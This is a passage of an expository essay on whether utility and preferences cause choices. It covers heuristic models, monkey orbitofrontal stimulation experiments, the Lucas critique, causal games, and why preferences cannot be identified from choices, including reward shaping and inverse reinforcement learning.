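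Moscati thinks this is no more realistic than Bernoulli's procedure. Even experts find the calculations hard. A person who converted 50% into 25% would have to know the true probability, know that the weight distorts it, and use the weight anyway. He also doesn't think it helps to drop the arithmetic and say that people just consult their preferences. People are often undecided, and which of two lotteries they seem to prefer can depend on how a researcher asks.

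The argument that people must know a probability before they can distort it is the weakest of these. A driver can misjudge a distance without knowing the true one, and people might misperceive probabilities in the same way.

Advocates of heuristic models say that they alone describe the real process. Their best-known model for gambles, the priority heuristic, has a person compare the worst outcomes first. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the lottery whose worst outcome is better. Otherwise she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if they differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the lottery with the smaller chance. If that doesn't settle it either, she takes the lottery with the larger top prize. (The chance of the top prize breaks any remaining tie.)

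In Moscati's example, lottery A offers a 10% chance of $120 and otherwise nothing, while lottery B offers a 15% chance of $50 and otherwise $5. The worst outcomes differ by $5, which is less than a tenth of $120 and so too little to decide the choice. Their chances, 90% and 85%, are also too close, so the heuristic selects A for its higher top prize. Someone who calculated each lottery's expected value would also choose A, because it is worth $12 on average and B is worth $11.75.

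Researchers could tell these two people apart by process tracing, which records the pieces of information a person looks at, in what order and for how long. Someone following the heuristic would go back and forth between the lotteries, comparing like with like, and would not need the 10% and the 15%. Someone who multiplied and added would need to pair every amount with its chance. In a lottery with three or more outcomes, someone following the heuristic would also ignore every outcome between the best and the worst. Moscati cites experiments by Glöckner and Betsch, Ayal and Hochman, and Fiedler as evidence that people do not ignore the outcomes in between. That counts against the priority heuristic as a description of the process, but it doesn't show that people multiply and add, since they can take a number into account without multiplying it by anything.

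Moscati also points out that the heuristic's proponents say people do not use it when one lottery's expected value is at least twice the other's. A person would then have to compare expected values to decide whether to use a heuristic that is supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

Much of the rest of Moscati's case depends on introspection and on how badly people do arithmetic. This is good evidence about conscious calculation, but the calculation could be unconscious, as it may be when a person catches a ball. Moscati anticipates this reply and says that theories about unconscious processes are stories whose only support is their success in accounting for choices, which is the same support that as-if models have. Neuroscientists have been collecting another kind of evidence since the 2000s.

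### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey picks one drop of juice A about as often as two drops of juice B, the relative value of A is 2. In the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, some neurons responded in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others responded to which juice the monkey chose, or to the value of the chosen option, whichever juice it was.

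*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022) explains why such findings matter to economists. Without neural data, scientists can measure the values relevant to choice only from the choices themselves, so explaining the choices by those values is circular. Neurons whose activity reliably follows the values provide another measure, though not a fully independent one, because researchers identify the neurons by comparing their activity with choices. Researchers can then check whether the match persists when conditions change. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) reports such a test in monkeys that tired of some rewards faster than others as they consumed them. The monkeys' choices shifted, and the neural responses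 followed the loss of value.

This evidence is still correlational, so the neurons might reflect how much a monkey likes a juice while another part of its brain makes the choice. Padoa-Schioppa says in a university report by Bhandari (2020), *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, that value signals can also guide learning, emotion, attention and movement.

### Changing the signal

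Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, therefore used electric current to change the neurons' activity in three rhesus monkeys. They could not simply excite the neurons for juice A and see whether the monkey chose A more often, because the neurons for the two juices are intermixed and current from an electrode reaches both. The researchers found two ways around this.

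In the first experiment, two offers appeared on a screen in turn, for half a second each. Coloured squares showed the type and amount of juice, and the monkey then chose with a glance. In roughly half of the trials, mixed at random with the others, the researchers delivered a strong current of at least 100 microamps during one of the offers. The monkeys leaned toward the offer shown without the current, and they chose less consistently when the current came during the second offer. These effects faded at lower currents. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, the comparison as well.

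This shows that activity in the area affects the choice, but the result alone is weak evidence about utility. A monkey that failed to take in what was on the screen might also choose the other offer more often.

The second experiment is more informative, because the researchers could predict the direction of the effect. They showed both offers at once and used a weaker current of 50 microamps, which makes nearby neurons fire faster without disrupting them. Their prediction relied on how these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. The neurons for a juice use their full range of firing rates whether its offers span 4 units of value in a session or 8. A given increase in firing therefore corresponds to a larger increase in value for the juice with the wider range.

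Let Δr be the full range of firing rates and δr the increase that the current causes. A juice whose offers span a range of values ΔV should then gain

δV = (δr/Δr) · ΔV

If ρ is the number of drops of B that the monkey finds as good as one drop of A, and values are measured in drops of B, the current should change ρ by

δρ = (δr/Δr) · (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)

Suppose the offers of A span 8 units of value, those of B span 4, and the current raises firing by a tenth of its range. This adds 0.8 to the value of A and 0.4 to the value of B, so if one drop of A was worth two drops of B before, it is now worth 2.4. If the ranges were reversed, the same current in the same place should favour B.

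The monkeys' choices shifted as predicted. Across sessions, the change in relative value correlated with the difference between the ranges, at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. These correlations are modest, accounting for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. Better evidence comes from 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions in which the researchers kept the same two juices, left the electrode in place and changed only the quantities on offer. The bias typically changed with the ranges. The monkeys also chose faster under the current, as they normally do when the chosen option is worth more to them.

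An electrode is too imprecise for a clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because it also excites the neurons that respond to the chosen juice or the chosen value. Ballesta and colleagues answer that these neurons could not have caused the bias, because they either do not adapt to the range or adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. The argument is good, but it depends on earlier recordings of how each type of neuron adapts. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) later found that weak currents could disrupt the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers.

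### How much of Bernoulli's theory this supports

The experiments are good evidence that something like utility helps cause monkeys' choices between juices. They also meet Moscati's demand for support that goes beyond fitting choices. The researchers still measured choices, but they altered a quantity inside the animal and used a theory about that quantity to predict which way the choices would shift. Gul and Pesendorfer could correctly describe the result as a change in the monkey's preferences, but a theory restricted to menus and choices gives no reason to expect that change, or to expect it to reverse when the ranges were reversed.

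However, the evidence covers only part of Bernoulli's procedure. The monkeys chose between guaranteed amounts of juice, so the experiments did not test whether the brain multiplies utilities by probabilities. The signal is also not a utility function with a fixed scale, since the same firing rate represents different values in different sessions. And a causal role for value doesn't make the monkeys perfect maximisers, since even without any current they chose inconsistently when two offers were close in value.

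Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results about whether choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the lateral part, which made the relative value of the juices erratic and choices more variable. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial part in rats, and the animals chose as before. The method evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' performance in another task known to depend on the medial part. The same group had earlier silenced the lateral part in rats, also without affecting choice. Both sets of results may be right, since the species and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to assume that every animal's choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex.

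In Bhandari's report, Padoa-Schioppa says the circuit responsible for choices between juices is also responsible for every other choice that depends on subjective preferences, and he mentions investments, elections, careers and marriage. The direct evidence in humans is weaker. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making in human frontal cortex* (2023), epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the reported value, but so did activity in many other places, and the study was correlational. The juice experiments also differ from an election, because a monkey makes hundreds of choices between the same two juices in a session and tastes the results, while a voter choosing between two tax policies chooses once, may never find out what the rejected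 policy would have done, and may simply follow a party. Her brain could still assign a value to each policy, but a juice experiment cannot show what that value depends on or whether she would have one without being asked.

Economists also apply the models to firms, which have no brain. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain. They reject the idea that economists should explain choices by brain processes, and they allow that firms can be agents. A firm might therefore have goals that cause what it does, even though no neuron encodes them. Evidence for this would have to come from an intervention on the firm itself. If the owners change the managers' target and prices change in response, the target was among the causes of the prices. If prices stay the same because a clerk adds 30% to cost every January, the firm may have looked like a profit maximiser for years even though the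 goal of making a profit had no effect on its prices.

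## How models of agents represent a change in the rules

If a rival opens next door, a manager who maximises profit will probably cut her price, but the clerk from the last section, who adds 30% to cost every January, will not. To forecast the rival's effect, an economist needs a model that specifies which of its parts would stay the same and which would adjust.

### What stays the same

Suppose that a baker's daily sales are

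q = 100 − 10p + u

where p is the price of a loaf and u is 20 on market days and 0 on other days. The baker charges 3 on market days and 2 on other days, so she sells 90 loaves on market days and 80 on the rest. Her books show higher sales at the higher price, and anyone who wants to forecast tomorrow's sales from tomorrow's price can rely on them. But if the town council fixes the price at 3 every day, she will sell only 70 loaves on an ordinary day. In Pearl's notation, the books show P(q | p = 3), but the council needs P(q | do(p = 3)). The coefficient of 10 survives the council's order, but the pattern in the books doesn't.

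Economists call such a coefficient a structural parameter, which they assume will stay the same under a stated class of interventions. The idea came from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, and Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) brought it into mainstream statistical economics. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a 1960s conference, Haavelmo suggests that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter β rather than the expected value of y for a given x. The volume includes a reply asking what βx could stand for, if not that expected value. In the bakery example, the two differ: expected sales are 10 loaves higher at a price of 3 than at a price of 2, but β is −10. They would agree only if the baker set her prices without regard to market days.

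The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that how much structure a forecaster needs depends on the question. A flour merchant can predict the baker's orders from her books as long as she keeps her habits, but the council has to know β. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that a model is structural only with respect to a particular class of changes. The 10 may still hold after a price order but not after a second bakery opens, because customers who can walk across the street are more sensitive to price.

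No one could find the 10 from the books alone, because the price and the market day always change together. Someone has to know about market days, or the baker has to change her price sometimes for an unrelated reason. The Cowles group of economists, to which Marschak belonged, concluded more generally that causal inference requires a model and prior ideas about the direction of causes. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, credits Christopher Sims with reopening that question.

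### When people expect the policy

The baker's customers take each day's price as it comes. People who plan ahead also respond to what they expect, which makes it harder to find anything that stays the same. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, directed this argument at the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. Their general form was

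yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y describes the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists put new values of x into the equation and left θ alone. But θ summarises how people behave, and their behaviour depends partly on what they expect x to be. A new policy can therefore change θ.

In one of Lucas's examples, consumers spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income worth as much to them as the income they expect. Suppose a woman spends 90% of hers. She has learned that many rises in income don't last, so when her income goes up for no known reason, she initially counts only 43% of the rise as permanent. An economist who has watched her for years will have an accurate equation for her spending. If the government now promises her an extra 100 a month for life, the equation predicts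 that she will spend about 39 more in the first month. She will actually spend 90 more, because she knows that this rise will last. The equation's error eventually disappears in this case, but Lucas shows that it never does if the supplement keeps growing.

The error can be large. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. A firm that buys a machine for 100 and resells it a year later gives up 114, including interest, and recovers 85, so a year's use costs 29. With a permanent 10% credit, the firm pays 90, but the resale price also falls by a tenth because buyers of new machines get the credit too. A year's use then costs 26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the resale price stays at 85 and a year's use costs 17.60. The temporary credit reduces the cost by almost four times as much as the permanent one. If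 firms without a credit this year also learn to expect one next year, they have a reason to delay purchases, and the difference in cost between years with and without the credit is about seven times the effect of a permanent credit. Lucas calculates a ratio of about 4.5 for a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, though he expects a smaller ratio if firms take longer than a year to adjust.

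His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but can't immediately tell whether other prices are rising too, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. If they have expected 3% for many years, the data will show a stable relationship in which output rises with inflation. A government that tries to use this relationship to raise output by keeping inflation at 6% will succeed only until sellers expect 6%.

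A model can make good short-term forecasts and still have this problem, because forecasters can keep revising θ as it drifts. Lucas's conclusion is only that if a model consists of people's optimal decision rules, and those rules depend on policy, then a change in policy alters the model. This doesn't establish how closely real people follow optimal rules, or that any particular forecast failed for this reason. Lucas also limits his proposal to policies that people understand. When a government acts without an announced pattern, he thinks economists can't predict how behaviour will change, so policymakers who want reliable forecasts must take citizens "into their confidence".

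*Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applies the critique by simulating new policies in existing models on the assumption that people form their expectations rationally. Drawing on work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, Grossman argues in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the approach Lucas developed with Thomas Sargent is open to its own objection, because governments choose policies for reasons too. An economist can ask what would happen under a different rule without asking why anyone would adopt it, but a forecaster also has to predict which rule the government will adopt. The public may already be trying to predict this too.

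### A higher fine

The same problem arises in a game with only two players. A potential violator gains 5 by breaking a rule and pays a fine F if the inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector 2, and she gains 8 if she catches a violation. With the violator's payoff first, the game is:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | 5 − F, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

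If F is more than 5, no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium. The violator would comply if he were sure of an inspection, but the inspector wouldn't inspect someone who was sure to comply, and without an inspection the violator would break the rule. In equilibrium, both players must therefore randomise, which they will do only if they are indifferent between their two options. If the inspector checks with probability *i*, violating is worth 5 − *i*F and complying is worth 0, so *i* = 5/F. If the violator breaks the rule with probability *v*, inspecting is worth 8*v* − 2 and not inspecting is worth 0, so *v* = 2/8.

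With a fine of 10, the inspector checks half the time and the violator breaks the rule a quarter of the time. Doubling the fine to 20 halves the inspection rate to a quarter and leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the violation rate is determined by the inspector's payoffs, which don't include the fine. To reduce violations in equilibrium, a government would have to make inspections cheaper or catches more valuable to the inspector. If each catch were worth 16 to her, for example, the violation rate would fall to an eighth.

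The inspector catches a violation in one encounter out of eight when the fine is 10, and in one out of sixteen when it is 20. A ministry that counted only convictions might wrongly conclude that the higher fine had halved the rate of violations.

Now suppose the law requires the inspector to check exactly half the time, whatever the fine. At a fine of 20, violating is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so violations stop. The same change in the fine therefore eliminates violations if the inspector cannot adjust, but has no effect on them if the inspector can.

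### Rules of behaviour as variables

An ordinary payoff table doesn't show who can adjust. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds this information with causal games, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, and arrows from causes to effects. In the inspection game, arrows run from both decisions to both players' utilities.

Hammond and colleagues then "mechanise" the graph by giving every node an extra parent that represents how its value is determined. For a utility, this parent contains the numbers in the payoff table, including the fine. For a decision, it is the player's decision rule, such as "inspect with probability one half". Decision rules become variables with causes of their own. Each player's rule depends on that player's payoffs and on the other player's rule, so the graph contains a loop.

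The modeller also has to specify how each decision rule responds to the variables that affect it. Hammond and colleagues call this specification a rationality relation. It can allow several responses to the same circumstances, because a player may be indifferent between them. If each player makes a single decision and the relations require best responses, the sets of rules that satisfy every relation are the game's Nash equilibria.

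With decision rules in the graph, an analyst can distinguish interventions made before the players settle on their rules from interventions made afterwards. For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then solves it. For a post-policy intervention, she solves the original game, keeps the players' rules and then makes the change. These terms refer to what the players know when they choose their rules, and not to the order of moves in the game. Raising the fine from 10 to 20 gives:

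| Who adjusts to the higher fine | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both players (pre-policy) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Neither player (post-policy) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only the violator | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the inspector | any rate | 1/4 |

The inspection game has only one equilibrium, but when a game has several, the answer to a causal question may be a set of values. Hammond and colleagues use an example in which a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to attend university. A firm sees only whether the worker attended. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and attending university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, because the firm favours graduates in some equilibria but not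 in others. If a lottery publicly assigns half of all workers to university, the firm can no longer infer temperament from attendance. Its best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25 in every equilibrium.

The calculation finds decision rules that fit together, but the arrows between the rules are easy to misread as a process in which the inspector notices something and cuts back. Her payoffs don't include the fine, so no arrow runs directly from the fine to her rule, and the fine can affect her inspections only through the violator's rule. His violation rate is a quarter both before and after the change, yet her inspection rate halves. At that violation rate she is indifferent, so every inspection rate is a best response. The inspection rate in the solution is the only one that makes the violator indifferent too.

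### Changes that only some players see

In the framework of Hammond and colleagues, either all the agents can respond to an intervention or none can. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let different agents see different changes. They prove that any intervention can be broken down into four operations, each a legitimate causal intervention itself: fixing a variable, fixing the mechanism behind a variable, adding a variable and removing one. To work out the effect of a change that only some agents see, the analyst solves the game as the least informed agents see it, fixes their decision rules, makes the next change, and solves the game again for the remaining agents.

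Two policies produce the third row of the table above. The government might raise the fine and tell only the violator, so the inspector keeps checking half the time because she thinks nothing has changed. Or it might tell both players about the higher fine but bind the inspector to checking half the time. Mishra and colleagues represent a binding commitment as an intervention that fixes a player's decision rule. In one of their examples, a player raises her payoff from 2 to 3.5 by promising to randomise evenly between two actions, because the other player then changes his choice. The promise works only if he knows about it. In the inspection game, however, committing to check half the time at a fine of 20 would lower the inspector's average payoff from 0 to −1, because she would pay for inspections that never caught anyone. A government that wants compliance would have to impose the commitment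 on her or pay her to make it.

Mishra and colleagues also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners each serve two years if both defect. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Bob still defects. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the example assumes that she picks either action with equal probability. The expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the only change was an added reward. But defecting is still at least as good for Alice as cooperating, whatever Bob does, and saves her three years if he defects. If she noticed this and defected, the total would remain at 4 years, so the increase depends on the assumption about how she chooses.

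*From Inference to Influence* (Vonk, 2026) applies causal games to national security, where adversaries respond to a new policy by changing their tactics, which changes the causal relations that analysts are trying to measure. In one application, Vonk models an attacker and a government that tries to deter it, and examines which factors most affect the equilibrium. This can show an analyst which assumptions matter most, but not whether they hold for the real attacker.

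### What makes the arrows causal

In *Making sense of game theoretic models*, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen argues that game theorists isolate people's incentives by imposing a particular causal structure on an interaction. A set of related games then encodes counterfactuals. For example, the inspection games with fines of 10 and 20 specify how the equilibrium would differ if the fine were different. On his view, a designer can use such counterfactuals to change a real institution only if the relations in the model approximate the causal relations in the institution. The claim that they do is a hypothesis about the world, and solving the games doesn't test it.

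Van Basshuysen cites the success of market design, such as the redesign of the system that matches new doctors with hospitals, as confirmation of his account. He adds that a model can help market designers even if it is very coarse or leaves some choices undetermined. That seems right, since a designer may need to know only that a rule removes the incentive to lie. But market designers also use experiments and computer simulations, so a design's success doesn't show how much the game model contributed.

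One objection to causal games is that they assume the rationality they would need to establish. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that to mechanise a game, a modeller must add assumptions about how the agents make decisions. They also assume that all the agents know the game's parameters. The graph has an arrow from the fine to the violator's rule because the modeller assumed, rather than observed, that the violator responds to his payoffs. Lucas's argument has a similar gap, because he rejects the assumption that θ is fixed but has to assume that people optimise and understand the policy in order to predict how θ will change.

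Defenders can reply that the formalism doesn't require perfect rationality. Hammond and colleagues note that a rationality relation could describe agents who settle for a nearly optimal result, randomise every action, or even minimise their expected utility. This flexibility is an advantage because modellers can state their assumptions openly and compare them, but it also means the formalism gives no reason to prefer one assumption to another.

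Suppose an official has years of data from a town with a fine of 10, where inspectors check half the time and a quarter of people break the rule. The inspectors may be choosing best responses or following a quota of one inspection for every two opportunities. The data fit both accounts, because at this fine and inspection rate people are indifferent between breaking the rule and obeying it, so any violation rate is a best response. If the fine rises to 20, the first account predicts that a quarter of people will still break the rule, while the second predicts that nobody will.

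The official could raise the fine in some randomly chosen districts and measure violations independently of inspections, much as experimenters have changed payoffs in similar laboratory games. But this would test assumptions about both sides at once, so if violations persisted, the official could not tell whether the inspectors had cut back or the violators had not responded to the fine. To test the inspectors separately, the official could leave the fine at 10 and secretly stage extra violations in some districts. Inspectors who choose best responses should check more often once they learn that violations have become more common, while those who follow a quota should keep checking at the same rate.

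## Why the same choices fit different preferences and beliefs

The town's records in the last section could not show whether inspectors were choosing best responses or following a quota. Even an economist who is certain that everyone picks the best option can't determine people's preferences from records of their choices, because different preferences can make the same option best. More data of the same kind don't help, and not knowing the preferences matters once someone changes what the options lead to.

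### Two students with the same record

Nora and Ivan each choose between two one-year courses. Course *a* leads to job X and course *b* to job Y, and for simplicity either job lasts forever. Nora enjoys course *a* and doesn't care which job she gets. Ivan dislikes course *a* but likes job X. Their payoffs are:

| | Course *a* | Course *b* | Each later year in job X | Each later year in job Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
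| **Nora** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ivan** | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Nora and Ivan both have a discount factor of 0.5, so each year of waiting halves a payoff's value. Course *b* is worth 0 to both of them. Course *a* is worth 1 to Nora. To Ivan it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + …, which is also 1 because the discounted later payoffs add up to 2.

Economists usually allow for some randomness in choices. In the standard version, the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing *a* over *b* equals the difference between the total values of *a* and *b*, measured in units of the noise. Nora and Ivan would then each choose *a* about 73% of the time. A researcher who watched one of them make the choice a million times still could not tell which student it was.

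Suppose the college rearranges its placements, so that *a* leads to job Y and *b* to job X. Nothing changes for Nora, but for Ivan *a* is now worth −1 and *b* is worth 2, so he prefers *b*. In the logit model, Nora still chooses *a* 73% of the time, but Ivan chooses it only about 5% of the time.

### Reward shaping

The two students belong to a large family of agents who would all make the same choices. Let r(*s*, *a*) be the payoff for taking action *a* in state *s*, β the discount factor, and p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define new payoffs

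r_h(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β Σ p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) h(*s*′) − h(*s*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. An agent with payoffs r_h chooses exactly as an agent with payoffs r does. Each year the new agent gains the discounted h of the next state and loses the h of the current one, so over a lifetime each year's gain cancels the following year's loss. Only −h of the starting state is left over, and that is the same whatever the agent does.

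Nora's payoffs become Ivan's if h is −4 for job X and 0 everywhere else. The payoff for course *a* is then 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, and the payoff for a year in job X is 0.5 × (−4) + 4 = 2.

The formula comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Engineers who train machines by reward often add extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but they don't want to change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

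The formula includes the probabilities p, so the match between r and r_h holds only in the environment it was calculated for. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two sets of payoffs can imply different behaviour once the same actions have different consequences.

Whether they do also depends on what a payoff is for. In the original version of the formula, the extra reward is attached to the move from one state to another. Suppose Ivan enjoys course *a* as much as Nora does, but has to pay a fee of 2 to enter job X. His payoff for *a* is still 1 − 2 = −1. After the college swaps the placements, however, the fee applies to course *b*, which is now worth −2 + 2 = 0, while *a* is worth 1, so he would stay with *a*. To forecast his response, a researcher needs to know whether the −1 reflects only his dislike of the course or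 includes the fee for the job.

### How much the data leave open

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as when to retire or whether to stay in school. The agent in such a model moves between states, picks one of a few actions in each, and weighs present payoffs against future ones. In inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists use similar models to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue the same rewards in new situations.

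Both groups care about circumstances nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and benefit most Danes.

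Choices alone cannot determine all the payoffs such a model needs. With 10 states and 3 actions, the model has 30 payoffs, but the data provide only 20 independent choice probabilities because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers correspond to the 10 values of h that a researcher could choose freely in the shaping formula.

The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that these models are not identified, meaning that even unlimited data on choices would not single out one set of preferences. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) assume that people know the true odds of moving from each state to the next. They show that a researcher must then fix three things in advance: the discount factor, the distribution of the random element in choices, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. She can then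 recover the payoffs of the other actions, but if she fixes the three things differently, she gets different payoffs that fit the data equally well. Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's result that any model of a forward-looking agent has an equivalent in which the agent gives no thought to the future. Nora's payoffs are an equivalent of this kind for Ivan's, because all of hers arrive at the moment of choice.

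Researchers often set the payoff of the reference action to zero in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" and show that a good fit proves little. A researcher can set the payoff of every action equal to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. The model will then fit perfectly and the agent's behaviour will be optimal, but each payoff will mix what the agent enjoys now with what she expects later.

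Randomness in an agent's choices can also be explained in more than one way. Economists usually assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that which option is best depends partly on temporary factors the researcher can't see. A common approach in inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the agent likes to vary her behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that both assumptions can lead to the same choice probabilities.

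### Beliefs against tastes

Magnac and Thesmar could leave beliefs out of the problem because they assumed people's beliefs are correct. Without that assumption, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She may think rain has a 50% chance and value a dollar equally either way. Or she may think rain has only a 25% chance but value money three times as much on a wet day, when she will need a taxi. Since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1, both accounts fit this choice and every other bet she could make on the rain.

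Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states. If we multiply the utilities in one state by a positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent's choices stay the same. Savage's theorem derives a single set of probabilities from choices only by assuming that a given outcome is worth the same in every state.

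New information would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a forecaster the woman trusts announces an 80% chance of rain. Under the first account, a dollar on a wet day should become worth 4 times as much to her as a dollar on a dry day. Under the second, in which she needs the taxi, it should become worth 12 times as much. Offering her a lift home would also distinguish them, because it would change her bets only if she had been worried about the taxi.

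Researchers usually assume either preferences or beliefs in order to infer the other. Most economists who estimate payoffs assume that people's beliefs match the actual odds. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust mention, Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. That works well for tennis because hardly anyone would dispute the payoffs, but few decisions outside sport have an official score.

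### When the agent makes mistakes

Real people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could still infer what people want. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They also assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

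For any reward function, some planner would map it to the observed behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore rewards and always produce that behaviour. A natural objection is that such planners are contrived and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation.

The main result is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function. Any such program needs only a little more code to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

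- she wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does;
- she wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and plans perfectly;
- she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

The proof requires a programming language in which operations such as "pick the largest" are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. A similar argument shows that every sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. If a woman wants money and pursues it competently, an observer could also say that she wants to be poor and is very bad at achieving it.

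Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if they are wrong, the sensible explanation would be only as simple as the absurd ones, so an observer still couldn't select it by its simplicity.

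People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer people's preferences from their choices.

Suppose the observer makes the modest assumption that people usually get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random. This rules out the woman who wants nothing, the woman who always picks the worst option, and the competent money-maker who supposedly wants to be poor. It doesn't rule out the woman who wants to do exactly what she does. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If people want to do exactly what they do, those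 with higher digits really do want to pay more. An observer can reject this by also assuming that nobody's taste in wine depends on a social security number, and few people would object.

So the reply that modest assumptions suffice seems right for cases like these, though the assumptions don't come from the data on choices. The reply is less convincing where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

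Evidence about how a person decides can also help distinguish her preferences from her beliefs. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. An observer who could read her decision procedure could distinguish these exactly opposite preferences by seeing whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. To do this, the observer must know what the parts of the procedure represent.

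The rival explanations agree about what the person would do in every situation, so an economist with a complete record of her choices could forecast her behaviour without deciding between them. Someone who wanted to help her, or to know whether a policy had made her better off, would have to decide. In practice nobody has a complete record, so choosing the wrong explanation can also lead to wrong forecasts. For example, a man who hasn't joined his firm's pension scheme may prefer the cash or may keep forgetting the form, and a reminder should change what he does only if he has been forgetting.

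### Forecasts that don't need the preferences

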